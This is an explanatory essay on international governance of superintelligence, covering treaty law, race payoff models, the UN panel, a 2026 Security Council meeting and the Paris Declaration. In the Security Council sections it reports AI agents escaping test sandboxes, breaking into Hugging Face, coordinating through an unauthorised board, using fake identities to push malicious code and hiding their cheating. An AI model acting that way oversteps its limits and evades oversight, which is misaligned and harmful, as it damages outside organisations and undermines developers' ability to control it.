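# Multilateral governance of superintelligence and the role of private firms in it

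## What superintelligence is, and whom international law can bind

Multilateral governance of superintelligence is the joint oversight, by several states, of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability. Much of it resembles older problems, such as who may inspect a nuclear plant or a chemical factory. A less familiar problem is that private companies build the technology, while international law places nearly all of its duties on states. In 2026 the United Nations, the American and Chinese governments and the companies each had a process or a proposal under way, but none had yet produced a treaty on superintelligence.

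### Terms and the state of the technology

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) defines it as performance at or above the human level across multiple cognitive domains. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

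Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so regulators often look at the size of the training run instead. They measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, and some proposals would cap the total. A FLOP threshold is easy to specify but also easy to set at the wrong level. Christoph, for example, would identify AGI development partly by training runs above 1,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for 24 hours, so the threshold is about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, a text generator from 2020 that few people would call AGI, took more than three times as much.

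By December 2026 AI had passed most experts in some kinds of work and still trailed them in others. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools and little supervision, often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. The researcher Sophie Huiberts called them the field's two big open problems in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026). AI also wrote most of the code at the leading companies and did a growing share of their research. It did less well at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a freelance project at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude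 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), up from the 2.5 per cent that Mazeika and colleagues found for the best agent in October 2025. AI was still short of superintelligence, but the gap was closing fast.

### Why one state's rules may not suffice

A model trained in one country can help someone in another to write malicious code or design a dangerous chemical. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may fail even within the state that adopts it, since residents can use foreign models and be harmed by accidents abroad. Cheaper training makes this worse. The paper cites estimates that the computing cost of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so abilities limited to a few companies soon come within reach of many others.

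Competition is the other difficulty. A government that slows its own developers falls behind rivals, and Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this fear as a formula. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number representing the intensity of the rivalry. If ψ = 1 and two countries each have a capability of 10, both score 0. If one then pauses while the other advances to 14, the first country's score falls to −4. Both therefore cut work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) to the minimum, below the level that would be best for the world. But this result follows almost directly from the formula, which, unlike some payoff tables, has no term for a catastrophe that would hurt both countries.

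### The race as a payoff table

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each choose to pause or advance. The value of each outcome already accounts for costs and the chance of catastrophe. A government does best if it advances while its rival pauses. The next best outcome is a joint pause, followed by a race in which both advance, and the worst is to pause while the rival advances. The payoffs below are invented but keep that order. Each cell lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

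| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two parties, A and B, must each choose whether to race or slow down. If A expects B to slow down, racing gives A a payoff of 5 and slowing down gives 3, so A races. If A expects B to race, racing gives A 1 and slowing down gives 0, so A still races. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to slow down does not change it, because each side still does better by breaking the promise.

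A penalty can make slowing down the better choice. If inspectors catch a racing country with probability *p*, and other states then impose sanctions that reduce its payoff by *F*, racing against a rival that slows down has an expected payoff of 5 − *pF*. This is less than the 3 it would get by slowing down too once *pF* exceeds 2, and above that threshold slowing down is better whatever the rival does. A sanction of 4 therefore deters racing if the chance of detection is above 50 per cent, while a sanction of 2.5 requires a chance above 80 per cent.

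Sanctions of that size against a great power are hard to arrange, so it matters what verification can do without them. If detection comes early enough for the honest country to resume its own programme, a cheat who is caught gets the contested race, worth 1, instead of an unanswered lead, worth 5. If inspectors catch three cheats in four, cheating on an honest rival brings an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, and the honest country averages 0.75.

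| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0.75, 2 |
| **A cheats** | 2, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

Each country now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival complies or cheats. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to bring down a stag. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Timely verification turns the first kind of game into the second. With these numbers, a country still needs a little trust in its rival, since it does better to comply only if it puts the chance of the rival's compliance above one in five. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly judges, without giving such numbers, that verification probably makes an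 agreement more stable, because a defector finds it harder to build a large lead and so gains less.

Verification costs money and exposes secrets. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that no government will accept a burden greater than its gain from cooperation, here 3 − 1 = 2. The model covers a single review period and allows no punishment after a breakout, so it leaves out the pressure that a long relationship can exert.

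Researchers disagree about whether governments rank the outcomes in this order. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round, while two safe ones earn 1 each. Without the risk of disaster, there is no dilemma, because both players prefer the race. Joint safety becomes the better outcome only when the accumulated risk of disaster can exceed about 13 per cent. A government that puts the risk below its own equivalent threshold has no reason to want an agreement, however good the inspectors are.

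*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues the opposite, that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The first table shows how that might happen if its 5 for an unanswered lead leaves out the chance that the leader loses control of its own system and, with it, everything. If that chance is above 40 per cent, the lead is worth less than 3, and a country whose rival slows down will slow down too, even without sanctions. Much of the dispute over whether an agreement is possible is therefore about how likely catastrophe is, and governments have no agreed estimate.

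### How a treaty binds

The main rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which 119 states had ratified by May 2026. The convention largely wrote down existing customary law. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title.

States sign a treaty once negotiators have adopted its text. If the treaty requires ratification, signing obliges a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. The state consents to be bound by the treaty's terms when it ratifies. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state may also attach reservations, which exempt it from particular provisions,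 unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with the treaty's purpose. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to consider carefully whether to allow reservations to an inspection clause.

A treaty enters into force when it meets the condition set in its text, commonly a fixed number of ratifications and sometimes the consent of particular states. Meeting that condition can take decades. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, requires the consent of 35 states and had 34 in October 2026. For superintelligence, which states join matters more than how many. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented, so one that entered into force without the United States or China would leave the largest developers outside it.

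From then on, each party must perform the treaty in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. It may withdraw on the treaty's terms. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. At that pace, a generation of frontier models would become outdated during the notice period.

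Under the Vienna Convention, if one party materially breaches a treaty, for example by violating a provision essential to its purpose, the others may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any of the others may suspend its own obligations. This rule fits arms control and would fit an AI race. An honest party can therefore go back to racing, which is the response in the second payoff table. Negotiators who want sanctions, as in the first table, have to write them into the treaty.

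A political declaration involves none of these steps. The *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that governments often choose the word "declaration" because they do not intend to create binding obligations, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But a declaration can be a treaty if the governments intend it to be, as Britain and China did with their 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. Leaders can issue a non-binding declaration in an afternoon, without a vote in any parliament, and can abandon it just as quickly, with political but not legal consequences.

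### Why companies are not parties, and when states answer for them

Only states, and international organisations with treaty-making power, can conclude treaties. An AI company cannot ratify one, although it may advise, observe or contribute money. Treaties usually regulate companies indirectly, through their governments. For example, a treaty might require each party to ensure that nobody on its territory trains a model above a threshold without a licence. The party's legislature then makes unlicensed training an offence, a regulator issues licences and inspects data centres, and national courts fine offenders. If the legislature fails to act, the state is in breach of the treaty, but the company can still legally train without a licence.

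If a company still causes harm abroad, the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility set out when a state is responsible for it. They were drafted by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but tribunals rely on them heavily. Their basic rule is that a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of those who act on its behalf. It is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company is incorporated there or has its nationality.

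Under article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a company's conduct is attributed to a state if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the leading case, *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that American money, weapons and training for the contra rebels did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control over the particular operations. In its 1999 *Tadić* judgment, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test, overall control, for organised armed groups. The Commission played down the conflict because the tribunal was judging an individual's guilt, not a state's responsibility.

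State ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's acts those of the state. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, a claims tribunal declined to treat the seizure as Iran's act without proof that the government had used its ownership to direct it. Tribunals have held states responsible where a company exercised public powers, or where the state used its control to obtain a particular result. By analogy, a subsidy or a defence contract would probably not make an AI company's training run an act of the state, but if the state instructed the company to use a model against a foreign network, that use would be.

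Under the standard of due diligence, a state can also break a duty of its own by failing to restrain private actors. If private individuals seize an embassy, as in the Tehran hostage case, the government is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it, though it is not responsible for the individuals' acts as such. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters because it must have known of them and had warned nobody. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the same court said due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly on both private and public operators.

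Due diligence is the more promising route for AI, though it has two weaknesses. It is a duty of effort, so a state that conscientiously licensed and inspected its companies but still missed a dangerous training run might not have breached it. The standard is also vague until states agree on which precautions a responsible government takes. A treaty could list those precautions. If it included licensing, a state without a licensing system would be in breach even before any harm occurred.

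### What an international body could do

Ho and colleagues distinguish eight functions for international AI institutions. Four concern research and access, and four concern rulemaking and enforcement. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI literature review by Maas and Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals into seven models. The two lists overlap heavily and can be combined into six functions.

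| Function | What the body does | Existing example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Establishes what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin evidence, political pressure |
| Standards | Sets rules for safe development and use | International Civil Aviation Organization | Slow procedure, fast technology |
| Verification | Checks that parties keep their commitments | International Atomic Energy Agency | Access to secrets |
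| Joint development | Conducts research or builds models in common | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Cost, diversion of scarce talent |
| Distribution of benefits | Gives poorer states access to AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spread of dangerous abilities |
| Enforcement | Makes violations costly | Bans on flights from uncertified jurisdictions | States must bear the cost |

Maas and Villalobos also list emergency response, for which a body would need authority to act within hours or days.

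Ho and colleagues describe a range of verification methods, from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to reviews of whether a government has good rules and enforces them, to inspectors in large data centres. Agreement gets harder with each step. A design by Trager and others, which Maas and Villalobos summarise, falls in the middle of this range. An international organisation would certify states and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators, and the members would restrict trade with any jurisdiction that lacked a certificate. This would keep company secrets within each country, but much of the evidence would stay there too, and the certificate would be only as reliable as the national regulator.

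Some functions support each other. For example, access to a jointly developed system could reward states that accept inspection, which would raise the value of cooperation in the payoff table. The same access could also give dangerous abilities to more actors, a problem Ho and colleagues do not claim to have solved.

Proposals differ on whether one body should do everything. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Christoph goes further and proposes a single organisation under the United Nations that would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI, run a joint research programme and distribute the benefits. The plan's final phase would last until the seventh year, which seems slow given the pace of the technology. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*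 (2024) predicts several institutions with overlapping tasks and no central authority. The general trend supports that forecast. The Institute for Law & AI review observes that states now tend to extend existing norms and bodies, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements. But with several institutions, a gap between two mandates is easy to miss until a company or a state has used it.

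Five questions bring out the differences between such arrangements, whether they exist or are only proposals:

1. **Whom does it bind?** It may create legal duties or only political ones, and the states with frontier developers may or may not be among the parties.
2. **Who decides?** Every member may have an equal vote, a small council may hold the power, or a single state may be able to block.
3. **How does anyone check compliance?** The evidence may come from the parties' own reports, from national regulators or from international inspectors.
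4. **What does a violator face?** The answer ranges from criticism to the loss of trade or access, and for many treaties it is only the other parties' right to stop complying.
5. **Where do companies sit?** They may be subjects of national law and nothing more, or they may advise, finance, help to write the standards or vote.

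## The United Nations route: panel, dialogue and Security Council

The United Nations deals with advanced AI mainly through a scientific panel, an annual conference and the Security Council. Nearly every state is a member, so countries that host no AI company but could suffer from one's mistakes have a voice there. The panel and the conference can only advise governments. The Security Council can give them orders, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. The United States, one of those five, objected to any global governance of AI at the Council's meeting on the technology in September 2026.

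### The panel and the dialogue

António Guterres, the UN's Secretary-General, convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. A year later all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement that included a promise of closer cooperation on AI. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325.

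The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they publish a report that reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Member states wanted these reports to be relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so the panel can tell governments that a danger exists and how good the evidence is, but it does not recommend particular laws. It has no power to demand documents from a company, test an unreleased model or enter a data centre, and its mandate covers only civilian AI.

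The dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It adopts no rules, and its chairs write a summary. The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The panel presented its first report, which Stokel-Walker describes as an attempt to give governments a common base of evidence. Tech Policy Press, which published Stokel-Walker's article, also ran a critique arguing that this preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

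The panel can work faster than its annual cycle suggests. In September, as the General Assembly opened, the panel issued a brief on AI agents that escape their developers' control, which described a break-in from only two months earlier. That is quick for the UN, though others had already investigated the break-in.

Changing either body's mandate will take longer. The General Assembly linked its review of both bodies to its review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both, told Stokel-Walker that this is the only chance to review them. He thinks it might give them "more teeth", so that they could start to work on norms and principles. In the meantime, any member state can propose a resolution on AI to the General Assembly, as the United States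 and then China have done, but such resolutions are only recommendations.

Oweke also complains that AI companies call on governments to act together and then fail to take part seriously when the UN discusses AI. The companies did have some presence in Geneva. Around the same time, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, launched a commission on AI whose more than 40 founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. But the commission concentrates on trust, access and practical uses, and has no authority over what its members build.

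### Why France went to the Security Council

Under the UN Charter, a substantive decision by the 15-member Security Council needs nine votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. A binding decision applies to every UN member without ratification. In 2004 the Council used this power, in resolution 1540, to require all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. It could in principle use the same power to require all states to license the training of frontier models.

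Holding a meeting is much easier, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes and the country holding the monthly presidency has a large say in the programme. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), a guide by an independent organisation that follows the Council. South Korea organised another in September 2025, where speakers called AI a "double-edged sword", in the words of the official summary, United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. France held the presidency in September 2026 and convened ministers on the 23rd for the first Council meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control, as Center on International Cooperation's *From the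 General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes.

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, later explained the decision in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). The main reason was an incident from 9 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI was running an internal test of AI agents in sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a French-American platform where developers share models and data. Barrot writes that they were looking for the answers to the exercise they had been set. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over the five days. The UN panel added in its September brief that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised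 message board.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every incident.

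Barrot writes that versions of Claude entered a company's infrastructure and used false identities in an attempt to release malicious code, although they were supposed to have no internet access. In at least one very similar case, the testers had left internet access on, according to Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident" (October 2026). In that test, run in July by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers' decision does not excuse the model's conduct, but it changes the lesson for regulators. A stronger sandbox would address the OpenAI case, but addressing the British one also requires rules on how evaluators set up their tests.

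France had little recourse under international law, because a case against the United States would have had to rest on due diligence, a standard that is still vague for AI. Barrot therefore had good reason to go to a political body instead of a court.

France still had to show that the subject belonged in the Council, whose task under the Charter is to maintain international peace and security. A company's failed test falls short of an armed attack. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, particularly in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. This argument is stronger than one based on the July break-in alone, because the Council already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as part of its work.

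### What the four guests asked for

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face attended the Security Council as invited speakers, as did Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel. Barrot writes that he decided to "summon" the company heads, but the Council cannot compel a private person to attend. None of the four had a vote, and nothing they promised there was legally binding.

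Bengio spoke first and was the most critical of the companies. Bengio said they admit that their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". During the summer, AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, which would have been criminal if humans had done it. Some people suspect that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but Bengio answered that independent experts had validated the evidence. The Council also heard a call to license frontier AI, which would require a company to get permission from a public authority before proceeding.

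Bengio also rejected the idea that competition leaves the companies no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." If that is right, the prisoner's dilemma describes the companies' position poorly. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI did not believe it was locked into a race, had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but added that the risks were bigger than any one company. Both statements can be true, since competitors may continue even if one company stops. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that in the week or so before the meeting, the two companies had called for a slower pace and then each released new models.

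Altman's requests were the most detailed. No level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, Altman argued, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and a company should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Read literally, that is a demanding test, because nobody can show that a risk is zero. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, lists the proposals that went with it:

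- common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, which would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance
- rapid reporting of incidents
- secure channels between governments, operators of infrastructure and technical experts
- rules that do not entrench the existing companies and that suit developers of both open and closed models

Altman also said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He and Bengio differ over who judges the safety case for a new model. Under a licensing system, a public authority decides before the company goes ahead. A common standard defines what a good safety case contains, but a company could judge for itself whether it had met the standard unless a government required an outside review.

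Amodei, who spoke by video, asked for narrow agreements first, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*. He said AI might match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, or sooner, and named two main dangers: misuse, for example by terrorists who want biological weapons, and models that outgrow their developers' ability to control them. He considered both serious enough for the Council, not only for ministries of technology. He also asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control.

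A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be easy to support, partly because it would change little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means. The more valuable part of Amodei's request is the work on verification. If governments learn to check reliably whether a model can help design a pathogen, they can use many of the same methods to check for other dangerous abilities.

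Delangue's company had been the victim in July. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, the Xinhua reporters 尚 and 谭 (2026) write that Delangue agreed with the other three that the rapid development of AI brings risks and makes regulation difficult.

### How the permanent members answered

The United States gave the clearest refusal. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a new global structure. He warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington instead offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected global attempts to regulate AI.

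China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and safety. Fu accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and forming technological cliques that other countries had to join. Fu argued that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology and should promote open-source models, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. Many Chinese companies release such models, so this position serves China's commercial interests. Open release also makes models harder to control, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

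Russia agreed that humans must control what AI systems do but wanted each state to choose its own controls. Its deputy ambassador said that any international dialogue should be inclusive, rest on consensus and take place between governments. A strict consensus rule would give every participant a veto, which only five states have in the Security Council. A purely intergovernmental dialogue would also exclude companies, which would make it hard to discuss systems that only they understand.

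Britain took the opposite view of the companies' testimony. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that the technology leaders were telling governments not to rely on them to prevent disaster: "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted transparent AI companies and better defences against accidents, and argued that countries would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Miliband promised to put the control of AI at the centre of discussions among the group, which brings together the largest economies, and to seek a single set of global standards.

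The G20 is a reasonable place to try because it includes the United States, China and most other countries with significant AI companies, and is far smaller than the UN. But it also works by consensus and issues political statements, so the American objection would apply there too. Britain may have more success with technical standards for testing than with anything that looks like a new institution.

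Barrot, who was chairing, said that AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control them. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when governments also had to regulate a technology to gain its benefits and avoid its worst harms. The comparison has limits, since governments ran the first nuclear programmes themselves.

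A binding resolution to create an international regulator had no prospect of passing given the American position at the time, and Russia's insistence on national control was another obstacle. A narrower text might have a better chance. For instance, none of the five members defended the use of AI to make biological weapons. The Council could also ask states to report serious incidents, which would not require a new body. Barrot later called the September meeting the first step in an international effort that would take time but was "irreversible", though a single briefing cannot guarantee that.

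### The coalitions outside the Council

States that want to move faster can act without the Council, but they can commit only themselves. Finland and Norway began a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September 2026. It creates no legal duty or institution. Its clearest influence so far was in Paris in November, when a group of governments and companies cited it as part of the groundwork for their own declaration, which Finland and Norway also signed.

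The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) is a political declaration signed on 9 November and published the next day. Unusually, heads of companies signed it alongside heads of state and government. The nine states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Their promises vary in strength.

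| Subject | Who | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | Commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format |
| Disclosure | Developers | Commit to disclose capabilities, limits and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate" |
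| Shutdown | Developers | Commit to mechanisms for stopping models within their control, including during training and internal use |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | Acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it |
| Internal governance | Developers | Recognise the importance of continuous monitoring, testing and protection for their own researchers |
| Liability | Governments | Recognise the need for clear laws on who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders |
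| Whistleblowers | Governments | Commit to secure and confidential channels |
| Incidents | Governments, researchers and developers | Commit to share information and set up early warning systems |

The promise about shutdown is the most concrete, and it fits the July break-in well. OpenAI's agents had escaped during an internal test, before any release to customers, so rules limited to products on sale would not have covered them. Other wording is weaker. A company that acknowledges the danger of removing a model's safeguards has not promised to prevent it. This danger is difficult for companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards.

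The signatories also promised to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, subject to those authorities' oversight and to independent evaluation. They gave no such role to an international body. On incidents, they agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Governments and companies kept the right to decide for themselves, and the signatories set no penalty for breaking a promise.

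The United States, China, Russia, India and Germany did not sign. Neither did Google, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX or any Chinese developer. In international law, states normally accept a duty and then impose it on their companies, but here Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted a political commitment that their own government had not. The competent national authority for most of their work is American, and unless it adopts the standards, the companies will be checking their own compliance, with help from whatever outside evaluators they let in.

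### An agency that would not license models

Chesterman and Hall propose a permanent International Artificial Intelligence Agency with no power to license models. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, had already described an agency of that name, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?*. The new proposal builds on the existing network of national AI institutes, public bodies that test frontier models and develop testing methods.

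Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya but not China, launched that network in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories want it to help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare between countries.

An agency of this kind would have three advantages. The institutes already employ people who can evaluate frontier models, and a new UN body would otherwise have to hire such people away from companies that pay far more. Governments would still decide which models to allow, so the agency would interfere less with the national control that Russia demanded. It would also need access to fewer commercial secrets, because an institute could examine a model in its own country and pass on only its findings.

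Such an agency could not stop a dangerous model from being built. If its experts concluded that a planned model was dangerous, they could only warn the government concerned, which could ignore them if it wanted to win a race. Each country would still have to pass its own law to introduce the licensing Bengio demands. Trager's certification scheme addresses this problem through trade restrictions on states whose regulation falls short, but the US government would probably see those as the kind of global governance it had rejected. The agency would also be limited by gaps in the network's membership. Most UN members have no AI institute and would depend on the findings of a few rich states, and neither superpower could rely on the network for reassurance about the other if China did not take part.

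### Is universal membership worth the price?

Many countries want a say in how AI is governed. In the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Most of those countries will never host a frontier developer. The digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their host governments can slow the race down, but that the UN can keep other countries from being "simply the track" beneath it. Broad membership is also practical, because cheaper training will bring dangerous abilities to countries that a club of today's AI leaders would have left out, and a data centre can move to wherever the rules are weakest.

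The most serious objection to the UN route is that it is slow. The panel and the dialogue took eleven months to go from the founding resolution to the first Geneva session, and the earliest possible review is fourteen months after that session. Amodei's forecast of one or two years from September 2026 ends while the General Assembly will be deciding whether to give the two bodies more to do. If the forecast is even roughly right, the UN would need working controls while it was still reviewing its advisory arrangements.

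The veto is a narrower problem than critics sometimes suggest, because it applies only in the Security Council. The General Assembly appointed the panel by majority vote over American opposition, but it cannot bind anyone. The UN can therefore issue advice by majority vote or make binding law through the Council, which either the United States or China can veto. It has no procedure for making binding rules against the wishes of the two states that matter most, and moving the negotiations to another forum would not change that. Oweke calls the task of persuading Washington to invest in the UN "extremely uphill".

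The lack of expertise is easier to fix. Oweke points out that the companies know more than governments and international bodies do, and the panel exists partly to narrow that gap. The panel still relies on evidence from others. Hugging Face compiled the timeline of the July break-in, and OpenAI confirmed its agents' part in the earlier RubyGems incident. At the review, governments could consider giving the panel the right to request such records. This would help it judge the next case without turning it into a regulator.

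Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*, that the UN was not in the driver's seat but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks national governments, regions or even the industry should handle whatever they can, and the UN should take on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

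A UN register of AI incidents would be modest but useful. Every country is a possible victim, so universal membership is an advantage, and no state would have to give up control of its own developers. Altman asked the Security Council for fast incident reporting, the Paris signatories promised to share information, and the United States and China agreed on their own narrow arrangement for AI incidents in the month the Council met. However, a company usually learns of an incident before any government does. Unless national laws require developers to report, a UN register would contain only the cases that companies chose to disclose or that victims discovered themselves.

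## The American and Chinese tracks

The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The figures come from the UN panel's first report, which Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of the hardware on which anyone could train a superintelligence. Their presidents met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, while each government continued to build its own group of partner countries.

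### What Washington rejects and what it accepts

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. He claimed a large lead over China in a race where "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*).

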